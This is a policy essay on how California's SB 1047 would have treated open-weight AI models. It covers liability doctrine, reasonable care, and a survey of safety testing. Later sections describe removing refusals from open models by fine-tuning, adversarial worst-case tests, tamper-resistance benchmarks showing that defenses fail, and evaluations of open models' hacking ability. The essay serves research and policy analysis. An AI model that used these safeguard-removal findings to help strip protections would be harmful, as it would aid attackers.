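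A developer facing a lawsuit could have argued for the literal reading, but a court would probably have rejected it. The bill directed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and it is hard to think of a purpose served by holding a company responsible for a $20 million modification of its model but not for a $5,000 one. Another clause would have covered many cheap fine-tunes anyway, because it counted a copy "combined with other software" as a derivative regardless of cost.

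The literal reading also has an absurd consequence for the exclusion of public information. Under that exclusion, covered models and their derivatives did not count as public sources. If a cheap fine-tune is neither a covered model nor a derivative, it becomes a public source. Someone could strip the refusals from a newly released model and post the result, and the developer could then claim that any dangerous information the model contained was already public.

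Even a developer that won on the literal reading would have gained little, because it still had to answer for the model it published. Suppose a model can explain how to attack a power grid but refuses to, and a stranger cheaply removes the refusal and carries out the attack. The modified copy might not be a derivative, but the developer's release of the original could still have materially enabled the attack, and (b)(3) and (c) both covered that. If the stranger instead added knowledge the original lacked, the developer would have been responsible only if its release made a material difference, whether or not the copy was a derivative. The developer would also have had the same testing duty, since post-training modification included fine-tuning at any price.

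The literal reading would have mattered more for attribution, because under it the developer would not have had to make the actions of cheap fine-tunes traceable.

The August floor may have hurt open developers in another way. Because of its own doubts, the Assembly committee had let the state adjust the fine-tuning threshold as evidence accumulated, so that responsibility could pass to the fine-tuner sooner. After August, the state could still lower the FLOP figure, but it could not make anyone who spent less than $10 million responsible for the modified model. The floor protected people who modify open models, as Calvin stressed, but it left the companies that publish those models as the only ones with duties under the bill for nearly all modified versions.

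A developer could not have passed that responsibility to downloaders through a license either, because section 22606(c)(1) would have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone in exchange for access to a developer's products. The developer could still have forbidden harmful uses in its license and sued people who broke the terms, but any liability to the state would have remained its own.

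### Duties that went on after release

Every year, the developer had to review its safety and security protocol to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry practice, and re-evaluate its safeguards. A company hosting its own model could add a better safeguard for every user. An open-weight developer could revise its protocol and improve its next release, but it could not change the copies already in use.

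The developer would also have had to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. This duty would have lasted while "the covered model or any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer" remained in, or available for, commercial or public use. If "the covered model" means the model wherever it runs, an open developer would have had to file for as long as anyone used a copy, with no way to end the duty. If downloaded copies count only as derivatives, the duty would have ended once the developer stopped using and offering the model. Mowshowitz read it the second way, as lasting while the developer still provided the model. The wording supports him, because limiting derivatives to those the developer controls would mean very little if "the covered model" included every uncontrolled copy.

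While the duty lasted, the statement had to assess the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable, and the risk that following the protocol would not prevent them. This assessment was not limited to copies the developer controlled. An officer of an open developer might therefore have had to report each year on dangerous modifications the company could not undo. Supporters of the bill could fairly regard these reports as useful information for the state, though the reports could also be awkward evidence in a later lawsuit.

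The developer would have had to keep its unredacted protocol, test records and audit reports for as long as the model "is made available", plus five years. The bill does not specify made available by whom. If other websites kept hosting the weights, the five years might never have begun, though storing some documents indefinitely is not a heavy burden.

The yearly audit was the most expensive of these duties, and the bill gave it no end date. From 1 January 2026, a developer of a covered model had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with section 22603. The audit could not block a release, so it was milder than the committee's June text, which from 2028 would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor before a developer could release a covered model. The audit concerned the developer's own conduct and internal controls, so the auditor would not have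 needed access to anyone else's copies.

Mowshowitz called the audit the first requirement in the bill that someone might reasonably say imposed real costs. He presumed that a company able to spend $100 million on training could easily afford it, though he noted that this was outside his expertise. That seems right for a large company that trains a covered model every year, because it would need an audit anyway and including an old open model would add only some work. The duty would have been a heavier burden for a research coalition that trained one covered model, published the weights and moved on. The bill defined a developer by the act of training, so withdrawing the model might not have ended the audits. The Government Operations Agency would have had to issue auditing regulations by January 2027 and might have set an end point in them, but the bill did not require one.

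## Whether releasing modifiable weights can count as reasonable care

Before release, developers had to meet most of the duties that covered copies beyond their control, and the bill judged most of those duties by reasonable care. In its August alert, the California Chamber of Commerce coalition asked whether publishing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not completely rule out a stranger later using it to cause critical harm. Courts have long faced similar questions about people who sell, lend or give away things that others misuse. Negligence law does not require anyone to rule out harm completely, but it can require people to keep a dangerous thing to themselves, so whether releasing open weights is reasonable depends on the model.

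### Ordinary care and other people's crimes

California's general rule is section 1714(a) of the Civil Code. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". Ordinary care means the same as reasonable care. An injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the injury. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides the rest.

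The duty of care exists by default, and courts decide on exceptions using factors from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 California Supreme Court case. The court considered how foreseeable the harm was, how certain the injury was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, and how blameworthy that conduct was. It also considered whether a duty would prevent future harm, what burden it would place on the defendant and the community, and whether insurance was available. Later decisions apply these factors to whole categories of conduct, so a judge would ask whether publishing powerful models should be exempt from the duty, and a jury would decide whether a particular release was careless.

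For open weights, the factors conflict. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung observed in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that many experts have warned of serious misuse and many frontier companies acknowledge the possibility, which tends to make it foreseeable. The connection between the release and the injury is looser, because a criminal has to obtain the model and choose to use it. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan added in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer can hardly foresee them all or insure against them.

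The criminal's involvement would not automatically excuse the developer. Californians generally have no duty to protect one another from criminals unless they have a special relationship, such as a landlord has with a tenant. But that rule covers people who fail to step in, and someone whose own act creates the risk owes ordinary care. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, and the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. Publishing weights is also an act, so in this respect it resembles the station's contest.

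Courts have limited this principle to protect ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan cites the rule that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid licenses. States disagree about the liability of gun makers, and van der Merwe and colleagues expected them to disagree about AI developers too. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), California's Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim against the maker of a gun used in a mass shooting, relying on a statute that restricted such suits. The Legislature repealed the statute the next year.

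Ramakrishnan thinks the law is unclear on how much liability AI developers should bear for misuse they could have foreseen. He rejects the answer "none", which he attributes to Andrew Ng, as "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He is one of the reporters on a project to work out principles in this area for the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the project and mentions the widespread use of open-source code for foundation models.

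SB 1047 would itself have imposed a duty of care, so an open developer sued by the attorney general could not have argued that the Rowland factors exempted it. Injured people could still have sued under the general law, where developers could have made that argument. A violation of the bill might have helped these plaintiffs because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explained, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

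The bill may also have counted some losses that negligence law ignores. Andreessen Horowitz argued in August 2024 that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most software use, and courts defer to those contracts by barring negligence claims for purely economic losses. That reason does not apply to strangers injured in a cyberattack, who have no contract with the developer, but the California Supreme Court has also rejected such claims from people without contracts. In 2019 it refused to let businesses recover income they lost because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles that had not damaged their property. A cyberattack on a payment network might similarly cost businesses $500 million in income without damaging their property, and the bill did not limit "damage" to physical damage. Mowshowitz replied to critics that what they wanted to do was either already illegal or would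 remain legal. He is therefore right about how carefully a developer had to act, but not necessarily about which harms it had to guard against.

### One release under three standards

Suppose a developer tests a covered model thoroughly, including versions with refusals removed, finds nothing alarming, and publishes the weights. Two years later, criminals modify the model with a fine-tuning method that nobody had thought of and use it to help them black out a city.

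Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage however careful it was. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the policy writer Dean Ball gives the example of a neighbor whose dog gets through a fence and damages a car. The neighbor has to pay even if the fence was excellent. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compared frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous activities. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he complained that current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

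Courts probably would not adopt Weil's rule for open weights on their own. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically decline to hold makers of dangerous objects strictly liable once the objects have left their control. The second point applies to open weights because developers have no control over them after release.

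An earlier version of the bill required reasonable assurance, which meant the developer's written protocol had to give good grounds for believing that the model and its derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have argued that nobody can have such grounds when new fine-tuning methods may be invented later, and the blackout would have seemed to prove it. Under reasonable care, a court would have asked whether a careful developer, knowing what was known on the day of release, would have tested more or kept the weights private. If nobody had thought of the method by then, the developer would have had a good defense.

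Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability for misuse covers too much. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. He doubts that courts would make the developer pay merely for releasing a model that teaches well, and fears that such a rule would discourage companies from offering useful models. The objection is especially strong for open releases, because a company that gives its model away receives little of the value other people get from it but would have to pay for the harm they do. SB 1047's final standard was much milder than the one Weil wanted.

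### A worked example

In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a formula. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the size of that harm. California judges tell juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, rather than giving them the formula, but lawyers argue about the same quantities.

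Suppose a company has trained a covered model that is good at finding weaknesses in industrial control systems. It has three choices:

- It can publish the weights now.
- It can host the model for six months while power companies use it to find and fix their own weaknesses, and then publish. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of approach staged release.
- It can host the model and never publish the weights.

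Waiting six months would cost the company and the public $50 million in lost benefits, and never publishing would cost them $300 million. These figures count only the benefits that open weights add, since people could still use the hosted model. The possible harm is an attack on the power grid that would cost $10 billion, including deaths.

The table adds the expected harm to the lost benefits for each choice. All the numbers are invented. The percentages show how much immediate publication raises the chance of an attack, compared with hosting.

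| What testing finds | Publish now | Wait six months, then publish | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little added risk (0.01%) | $1 million | About $50 million | $300 million |
| Serious capability (5%), and waiting lowers the added risk to 4% | $500 million | $450 million | $300 million |
| Serious capability (5%), and waiting lowers the added risk to 1% | $500 million | $150 million | $300 million |

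If testing had found little added risk, publishing immediately would have been the least burdensome choice and would easily have counted as reasonable care. The developer would still have had to take reasonable care to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, but ordinary refusal training would probably have been enough. People who downloaded the weights could have removed that training, but the model would have added almost nothing to what they could already do.

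If testing finds seriously dangerous capabilities and waiting wouldn't help much, the careful choice is to keep the weights private, and section 22603(c) would have forbidden publishing them. But if power companies can repair most of their weaknesses in six months, publishing after that wait is better on balance. Section 22603(c) would then have prohibited an immediate release but not necessarily a later one.

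Publishing the weights now and never publishing them cost the same when publishing adds 3% to the chance of an attack. This break-even point falls to 0.3% if the harm would cost $100 billion, as a pandemic might, or if a court counts only the company's own losses from keeping the weights private and these come to $30 million. An open developer's case therefore depends heavily on courts counting the benefits to other people, which Timothy B. Lee was not sure the bill allowed.

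Releasing modifiable weights can probably count as reasonable care under negligence law. Ramakrishnan considers this the main advantage of negligence over strict liability, and most of the benefits he lists for open release go to the public. Outside researchers can study a model's internal workings, which they generally cannot do through a hosted service, and open models may weaken the largest companies' hold on the market. He also lists public harms, including the help that advanced weights could give foreign militaries.

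### Where the release ban went further

Section 22603(c) forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it did not mention care. Under a literal reading, a developer that tested diligently but missed a danger would have broken the law. A court would more likely have judged the risk by what a reasonable developer could have known at the time, because "unreasonable risk" is a term from negligence law. Under the standard definition, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act or of the particular way of doing it.

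The phrase "the particular way of doing it" matters for open weights. If a hosted service would give people most of the benefits, the developer can justify publishing the weights only by the benefits of openness itself. The example therefore compares publishing with hosting, not with abandoning the model.

A court might also have refused to weigh benefits against a large enough danger. In the example, avoiding a six-month wait can justify a release that adds a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Jurors might find that outrageous whatever the model was worth to its users. Ramakrishnan partly answers this objection by suggesting that with truly gigantic risks, the total harm and benefit to society may plausibly matter more than fairness between the two parties in court. This supports weighing harm against benefit, but a jury would still have had to decide how to value a thousand lives against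 cheaper software.

### The four factors

Section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's enrolled text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
3. how the protocol and its implementation measured up against the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
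4. how well and how rigorously it looked into, recorded and managed the risk that its model would lead to a critical harm.

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive," so the quality of a developer's protocol would not by itself have decided a case. The text also applied the factors only to reasonable care. They therefore did not directly govern the release ban in 22603(c), although a court would probably have considered the same evidence for both.

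An open developer could have done well on the quality of its safety protocol and on how faithfully it followed that protocol. The protocol might commit the company to publishing only models that stay below a stated level of dangerous capability after its own experts have removed the safeguards. The company could keep that promise and prove it. But it could not have promised to monitor how people used the weights, and the attorney general might have called the protocol worse for that reason.

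Under the fourth factor, thorough testing counted in a developer's favor. The protocol's testing procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". Relying on safeguards that users can remove is hardly appropriate for an open model, so the developer would have had to test what the model could do without them.

Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from looking for risks, since whatever they find can become evidence against them. SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring testing and giving credit for doing it rigorously, but the worry remains stronger for open developers than for closed ones. A hosting company that discovers a dangerous ability can add a filter and still release the model, whereas an open developer may have to give up the release and so has a stronger reason not to look.

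The third factor might have hurt open developers most. Developers of the most powerful models mostly keep their weights private, so they can use safeguards that require hosting the model. If a court had compared an open developer's precautions with theirs, the open developer's would usually have seemed weaker.

The factor compared protocols, and nothing in the list mentioned how a company releases its models. Because a protocol's quality depends on how well it manages the risks of a particular model, an open developer could argue that rules for monitoring accounts have no place in its protocol. The attorney general could answer that a company that gives up the ability to monitor users needs stronger precautions elsewhere, and that the bill's definition of a protocol expressly included the risks of enabling other people to create derivatives. That answer is strong when the model is dangerous,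 but an open developer needs little monitoring if its model is harmless without safeguards.

The closed companies' practice of withholding weights would not have settled the question under negligence law either. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says that American courts judge negligence by "reasonable practice" and not merely by common practice, but Van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts give strong weight to safety-oriented industry customs. Companies keep weights private partly for safety but also because they sell access to the models, so an open developer could argue that a custom with a commercial motive is poor evidence of what care requires. This defense would be stronger if closed developers had published their reasons for withholding weights without mentioning safety.

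The comparison group might also have included open developers, because the third factor applied to "comparably powerful models" whether or not the bill covered them. For a model like Grok 4, these would have included Kimi K2.5 and perhaps other open models whose training costs were too low for the bill to cover them. SB 1047 would not have required their developers to have a protocol, so a covered open developer that followed one faithfully would have compared well with them. But a court might have decided that a company without a protocol offers no basis for comparison.

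### Which harms counted

For a harm to count, a covered model or derivative had to cause or "materially enable" it, and the bill did not define "materially". Ordinary California law similarly requires the defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the injury, and it usually isn't one if the same injury would have happened anyway. The sponsors read the bill in much the same way.

The March 2024 test was more explicit, since it required that the listed harms be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The final text did not include this measure, but it added three exclusions. One excluded harms that the developer's own conduct did not materially enable, and another excluded harms from publicly available information. Both mattered to any open-weight developer.

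The other exclusion covered harms from a covered model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause the harm. For example, if criminals had used an open model only to translate the menus of a hacking program, the model's developer would not have been responsible for the attack. This would have helped open developers because people can build published weights into almost anything without asking.

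SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that was already public. Covered models and their derivatives did not count as public sources, but the bill ruled out only those, so uncovered AI models apparently could count. If Kimi K2.5, which fell far below the thresholds, would give an ordinary person the same instructions for a cyberattack as a covered model, then harm resulting from the covered model's instructions would not have been a critical harm.

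Capable open models below the thresholds would therefore have made it easier to publish models above them, because each improvement in the uncovered models would have added to the information a covered developer could release without consequence. Grok 3 would benefit most clearly among the models xAI has promised to publish, because open models outside the bill have matched even its successor. Any dangerous information Grok 3 could give people is probably available from one of those models.

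Distillation strengthens this effect. A small model trained on a covered model's answers is not a copy of the covered model, so it is not a derivative under the bill's definition. If the small model stays below the thresholds, its answers would count as public information even though some of its knowledge came from a covered model.

The exclusion applied only to information that a model outputs, so it would not have protected the developer of a model that carried out a cyberattack by itself. It was also unclear how easy the information had to be for an ordinary person to get. Information might not have counted as accessible if getting it required fine-tuning an uncovered model to stop it refusing dangerous questions, or reading hundreds of specialist papers. A model that assembles facts from such papers and corrects a beginner's mistakes may also provide help that was not otherwise available,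 even if each fact was already available.

The answer is less clear when the alternative is another covered model. Suppose that, in the worked example, a rival has already published a covered model that is just as good at attacking power grids. The company's release raises the chance of an attack by perhaps 0.01% compared with a world that already has the rival's model, but by 5% compared with a world that has no covered models. The company can publish under the first comparison, where the expected harm is $1 million, but not under the second, where it is $500 million.

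Ordinary negligence law would use the first comparison, since a careful person considers the world as it is. The developer could also cite the exclusion for harms that its release did not materially enable, arguing that the attackers could have used the rival's model instead. The attorney general would answer that the legislature had deliberately barred covered developers from pointing to one another's models. That bar is sensible, because two companies that published equally dangerous models could otherwise each blame the other and both escape liability. The developer has the better argument on the wording, because the bar appears only in the clause about information, but no court ever had to decide the question.

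### How far a developer could have known in advance

Lawyers who agree that negligence law should apply to frontier AI disagree about how much to rely on it. Van der Merwe and colleagues gave it a supporting role, mainly to fill the gap until regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied that liability should come first because it directly addresses the central policy problem. Ramakrishnan concluded in 2026 that liability alone is inadequate and that regulation before release is urgently needed. SB 1047 combined the two approaches by imposing duties before release and using a negligence standard to judge whether developers had met them.

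Developers can only partly prepare for such a standard. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is meant to help developers understand their exposure and how to reduce it. But a company can't predict from general advice whether a jury will think it should have withheld a particular model.

Ng raised this objection when he imagined a prosecutor persuading a jury, years later, that sincere precautions had been unreasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues support part of it. They called foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable" concept and noted that courts produce new rules slowly, because tort cases can take years or decades and most settle before judgment. Jurors who know that a disaster happened may also overestimate how obvious it was beforehand.

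SB 1047 did not specify whether a judge or a jury would decide if a developer had taken reasonable care. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that judges decide the state's suits for civil penalties under California's unfair competition law. But a suit over reasonable care looks more like an ordinary negligence case, so a developer could not have counted on avoiding a jury. Either way, the test results and protocol that the bill required would have shown what the developer knew at the time, giving it some protection against being judged in hindsight.

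Andreessen Horowitz suggested that the bill might be unconstitutionally vague, especially because of its criminal penalties. Its objection was to the "reasonable assurance" standard and the perjury provision, both of which the August amendments removed. Reasonable care, the standard in the amended bill, is among the most familiar in American law, and a court would be unlikely to strike it down as too vague.

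In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a way to give developers an answer in advance. Private bodies authorized and overseen by government would certify developers that chose to take part, and those developers would be protected from tort liability for "customer misuse". SB 1047 had no such safe harbor. Ball's plan might itself need adjusting to suit open developers, since someone who downloads free weights is not obviously a customer.

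The enrolled bill allowed open release of some large models, contrary to what the Chamber's coalition claimed. A developer could have complied by testing a model without its safeguards, finding little added risk, and publishing it. No clause required safeguards that nobody could remove. The critics were right about models whose abilities without safeguards would make a critical harm substantially more likely. If no precaution short of withholding the weights would have reduced that risk enough, section 22603(c) would have required the developer to withhold them. For models between these two cases, a careful company might have published lawfully without knowing at the time whether a court would agree.

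## What testing and safeguards can show about open-weight models

The safest way to publish a covered model's weights under SB 1047 would have been to show that the model would add little risk even after someone removed its safeguards. In 2024 developers had few examples of such tests to follow. Since then, OpenAI has attacked one of its own open models before releasing it, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and government institutes have measured what the strongest open models can do.

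### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that refusal rates show little about what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can change the model first. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and measured the result.

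They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it on biology and hacking, using the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

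In biology, the team used four main tests, which covered practical laboratory know-how, errors in published procedures, the stages of creating a biological threat, and troubleshooting. For the troubleshooting test, scientists with doctorates wrote 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, and 12 experts supplied a human baseline. The fine-tuned model beat the experts on some knowledge questions but fell short at finding errors in procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the four tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

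The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, but DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 came near it on most tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran further tests with OpenAI and found that gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

The model's hacking ability improved much less. The team trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on that test rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters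 of them. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, without significantly advancing it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" in either field.

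### How far this would have satisfied the bill

No release has come closer than gpt-oss to the testing that section 22603 described, although the model was far too small for SB 1047 to cover. OpenAI assessed the dangers before release, tested fine-tuned versions as the bill would have required, and published enough for outsiders to criticize the work. Money would not have been an obstacle to such testing, because OpenAI assumed its attacker would have a budget of at most a tenth of the computing cost of the cheapest model the bill covered. A smaller developer might have had more trouble matching OpenAI's training expertise.

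The study covered biology and cybersecurity but not the bill's other critical harms, such as those from nuclear weapons. OpenAI also did the evaluation itself, apart from SecureBio's part and comments from outside reviewers. SB 1047's yearly audit would not have required anyone to repeat the tests.

Any such study can prove that a model is at least as dangerous as the testers managed to make it, but not that nobody could make it more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that better tools might have raised the scores. They also could not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could be. That underestimate makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it strengthens their conclusion about marginal risk, the risk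 that a release adds to what people could already do.

They warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open models could become dangerous without any single release making a clear jump. Suppose each release makes a novice 10% more likely than the one before to complete some dangerous task. Every developer could accurately report a small marginal risk, yet after ten releases the novice's chance would be 2.6 times what it was at the start. SB 1047's rule on public information would only partly have prevented this, because a developer could still have pointed to models the bill didn't cover.

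Developers have since relied on marginal risk more openly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offense and loss of control. The rating means that the model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or widen the range of threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". For biology, Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open models, and it brought in outside companies for some tests, including one of hacking ability. The report says Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures describe the model as released, so they are open to the objection that Wallace and colleagues made a year earlier.

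Expectations are moving toward OpenAI's method. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open release, and says that auditors need full access to the weights. If SB 1047 had been in force and developers had widely adopted that practice, a company that tested only the version of its model trained to refuse harmful requests would have struggled to claim it took reasonable care.

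### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Testing can show that a model is harmless without its safeguards. If the tests show that it isn't, the developer needs a safeguard that downloaders cannot remove. Researchers have been looking for one since before SB 1047 was introduced.

Ordinary refusal training does not qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove refusals from an open model, but that highly motivated criminals are a concern. Users need less skill each year because other people remove the refusals and post the modified models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already published thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

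In August 2024, the month the Legislature passed SB 1047, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune it. Later researchers found that TAR struggled against real fine-tuning attacks and made models less fluent. Developers of other safeguards often reported that their methods withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (a step is one small update to the weights), but the best of them lasted only several hundred steps when independent teams attacked them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this finding as the current state of the art.

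To make such claims comparable, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The researchers searched for the most effective settings for each attack and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. For all 21 models, including five with special defenses, the most effective attack produced a score above 0.74, so none of the defenses tested kept a model refusing. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, and the scores measured willingness to help with something dangerous, not the ability to do so.

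An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable, so a defense could in principle work by preventing either. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why these defenses weaken as training continues, sorts existing methods by which of the two they target. It assumes, as a developer releasing open weights must, that the attacker controls everything after release, including how long to keep training.

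The most promising results come instead from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents on biology related to biological threats. One filter dropped any document containing at least two words from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. This two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

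The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about biological threats. The team then fine-tuned them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the other defenses.

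It is unknown whether this would protect a frontier model. The test models were far smaller than any the bill covered, and the team measured knowledge with short questions, which are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, a tiny effort compared with the millions of dollars OpenAI assumed its attacker would spend. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A second defense reduced that problem, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues observed that this weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the documents hardly needs the model to repeat them. That holds for single facts, but less well for a model that can combine many documents.

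OpenAI's filtering results were discouraging. It roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did no worse in biology than o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving the data on a topic is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict Deep Ignorance. Reflection has not gone as far as Deep Ignorance either. Its filters for Beam removed personal data and sexual material, and it postponed filters tailored to individual harms until later models.

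Casper and colleagues, who include researchers from several universities and the UK institute, reviewed this work and found that filtering holds up best when developers remove whole areas of science, and works badly for general behavior such as refusing requests or avoiding abusive language. They left the question open for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. OpenAI's hacking results suggest a further difficulty. If a model fails at cyberattacks mainly because it manages long tasks badly, ordinary progress at long tasks will make it a better hacker whatever its developer filters out. Casper and colleagues also concluded that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering difficult.

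### What the strongest open models can do

Since the bill failed, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, have regularly tested open models. Both compare new open models with earlier closed ones and express the difference in months.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, some suitable for a novice and others for an expert with ten years' experience, and also tested them in simulated company networks. The hardest network it described, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered general ability as well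 as hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarized CAISI's earlier test of the DeepSeek model.

| Open model | What the testers measured | Comparable closed model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | Leading US models | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
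| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |

Open models' lag in hacking ability narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for those released between January and September 2025. The size of the gap depends on the test, and AISI trusted its network simulations less because it has only a few of them. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

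Kimi K3 raised the level again a few weeks later. The two institutes tested it together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

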